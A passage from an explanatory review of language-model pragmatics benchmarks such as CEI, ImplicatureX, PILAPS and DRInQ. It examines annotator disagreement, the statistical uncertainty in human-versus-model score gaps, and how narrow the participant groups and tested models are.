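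Annotators may disagree because they are careless, because the question is unclear, or because a remark supports several readings. Chun and colleagues favour the last explanation and offer two pieces of evidence from the patterns of disagreement.

In 38 of the 94 three-way splits, the annotators agreed on whether the emotion was pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, and in 34 of those all three rated it unpleasant. Random disagreement could produce this pattern, contrary to what Chun and colleagues argue, because most of the scenarios are unpleasant. If each annotator rated 71% of scenarios unpleasant without reading them, all three would rate the same scenario unpleasant 36% of the time, which is the rate observed in the splits.

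The second uses a standard diagram that arranges the eight emotions in a wheel, with similar ones side by side. When two annotators disagreed, they chose neighbouring emotions 31.4% of the time, compared with 28.6% expected by chance. With 608 disagreements, a difference that small could easily be luck. Annotators most often confused anger and surprise, which are not neighbours on the wheel.

The pleasantness ratings across all 300 scenarios are better evidence. Annotators' consistency was 0.40 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), about twice as high as for how intense the emotion was or how much in control the speaker seemed. They evidently shared some sense of how bad the speaker felt, even when they chose different words for it.

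The working conditions also suggest carelessness and confusion. The students labelled 60 scenarios in about an hour, as a graded assignment and without a practice round that gave them feedback. For each scenario, they had to read the scene, choose an emotion, give four ratings and write two to four sentences of explanation, and the median time for all of this was about a minute. The detailed guidelines asked for the speaker's emotion, but an introductory overview referred to the listener's, which may have confused some students.

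A single scenario can show both kinds of disagreement. A sibling who has been skipping chores is about to go out just before dinner, and the speaker says, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go; I can make dinner again." The annotators chose sadness, surprise and joy. Sadness fits, and surprise at the sibling's nerve is at least defensible, but joy fits only if the cheerful words are taken at face value.

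Having the same students relabel the scenarios a few weeks later could separate the explanations. If they changed many of their answers, much of the disagreement would be noise. If they repeated their answers and still disagreed with one another, the disagreement would reflect stable differences in how they read the remarks. Cao and colleagues had one annotator rescore the quality of a sample of their Chinese translations after two weeks, but they did not run a similar check on judgments of what speakers meant.

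More annotators per scenario would also help. When nine people in ten favour one of two readings, a group of three will split two to one 27% of the time. A two-to-one split in CEI could therefore come from a clear remark or an ambiguous one.

The released labels also allow a different scoring method, in which a model would get a third of a point for each annotator who chose the same emotion as it did. In the dinner scenario, surprise and sadness would get equal credit. The highest possible score would be 61%, and the natural human comparison would be the 32% agreement between annotators. Anyone could calculate these scores, since Chun and colleagues also released the models' answers.

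Arai and Ren report that 80.8% of DRInQ items reached the required agreement of four in five annotators, and they dropped the others. This makes the gold answers clearer, but the test can't measure how a model handles remarks that readers interpret differently. In a conversation, the best response to such a remark may be to ask what the speaker meant.

### How much the number of items matters

The standard error estimates how much a model's score would typically vary if researchers drew new sets of similar items. For a proportion *p* on *n* items, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

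On ImplicatureX's 50 natural items, people recognized 78% of the implied meanings and Llama 3.3 70B recognized 60%. If we treat the two scores as coming from independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.78 × 0.22/50 + 0.60 × 0.40/50) ≈ 0.09

The difference of 0.18 is about two standard errors, which is the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost 0 to 0.36.

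People and the model judged the same 50 items, so the standard error of the gap between their scores depends on how many of the same items they both missed. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues don't report this overlap, so the standard error could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.11.

The smaller gap on ImplicatureX's constructed exchanges is better supported. People scored 91% and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81% on 144 items, so the standard error is only about 4 points and the 10-point gap is 2.5 times that. The gap in belief update on natural conversation, 72% against 40%, is more than three standard errors. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap, but the different pass marks for people and models could account for part of both.

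Gemini-3.5-Flash answered 19 of the 20 English irony items in PILAPS correctly, or 95%. Each item is worth 5 points, so two more mistakes would have brought it level with people. It leads people by 10 points over all 60 English items, but the standard error could be as large as 7 points. Cao and colleagues treat their human scores as descriptive and leave them out of their statistical tests.

Asking more models the same questions does not solve this problem. Eight models with three prompt wordings give 24 answers to each item, but an unusually easy item will be easy for most of the models. Cao and colleagues allow for this by grouping the answers to each item in their analysis. They still find that the odds of a correct answer were about half as high on sitcom items as on constructed ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This finding uses only the models' answers, so it doesn't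 depend on the ten people in each language group.

The 21-point gap on DRInQ's 400-item hard set is about seven standard errors. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but the way Arai and Ren selected the items might. A larger set selected in the same way would measure the gap more precisely without removing any bias from the selection. The 2-point difference between o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is less than one standard error, so it is weak evidence about which model is better.

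### Which people and which models

These scores come from narrow groups of speakers. PILAPS's participants, including the Chinese speakers, were Cambridge students, and CEI used students from one American college. ImplicatureX recruited graduates in Canada, the United States and Britain. DRInQ's annotators were older, averaging 45, but 54 of the 62 lived in the United States.

This matters because politeness and indirectness vary between cultures, as Ma and colleagues point out in their survey of pragmatics datasets. They also found that few research teams collect new language from people, because participants are hard to recruit. Most build on existing datasets, so any narrowness in the original material carries over. The survey's overview of task types cites only two resources for speech-based tasks, although tone of voice often reveals irony.

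Language coverage has improved since that survey. Cao and colleagues list two benchmarks from 2026. MIDI tests idioms in 18 languages, and VakyArth covers five pragmatic phenomena in Indic languages. A good score on either would not show that a model can follow a long conversation in those languages.

The newest models tested on the ten datasets are Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both in PILAPS, and a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, in ImplicatureX. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which are among the strongest models of late 2026.

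The older gaps are a poor guide to how those models would do. GPT-4 had already matched people on SwordsmanImp in 2023, and Gemini-3.5-Flash did about as well as people or better on every sitcom task in PILAPS. But a newer model won't necessarily score higher on every test. GPT-5.4 scored below the much older Llama 3.3 70B on ImplicatureX's natural conversations.
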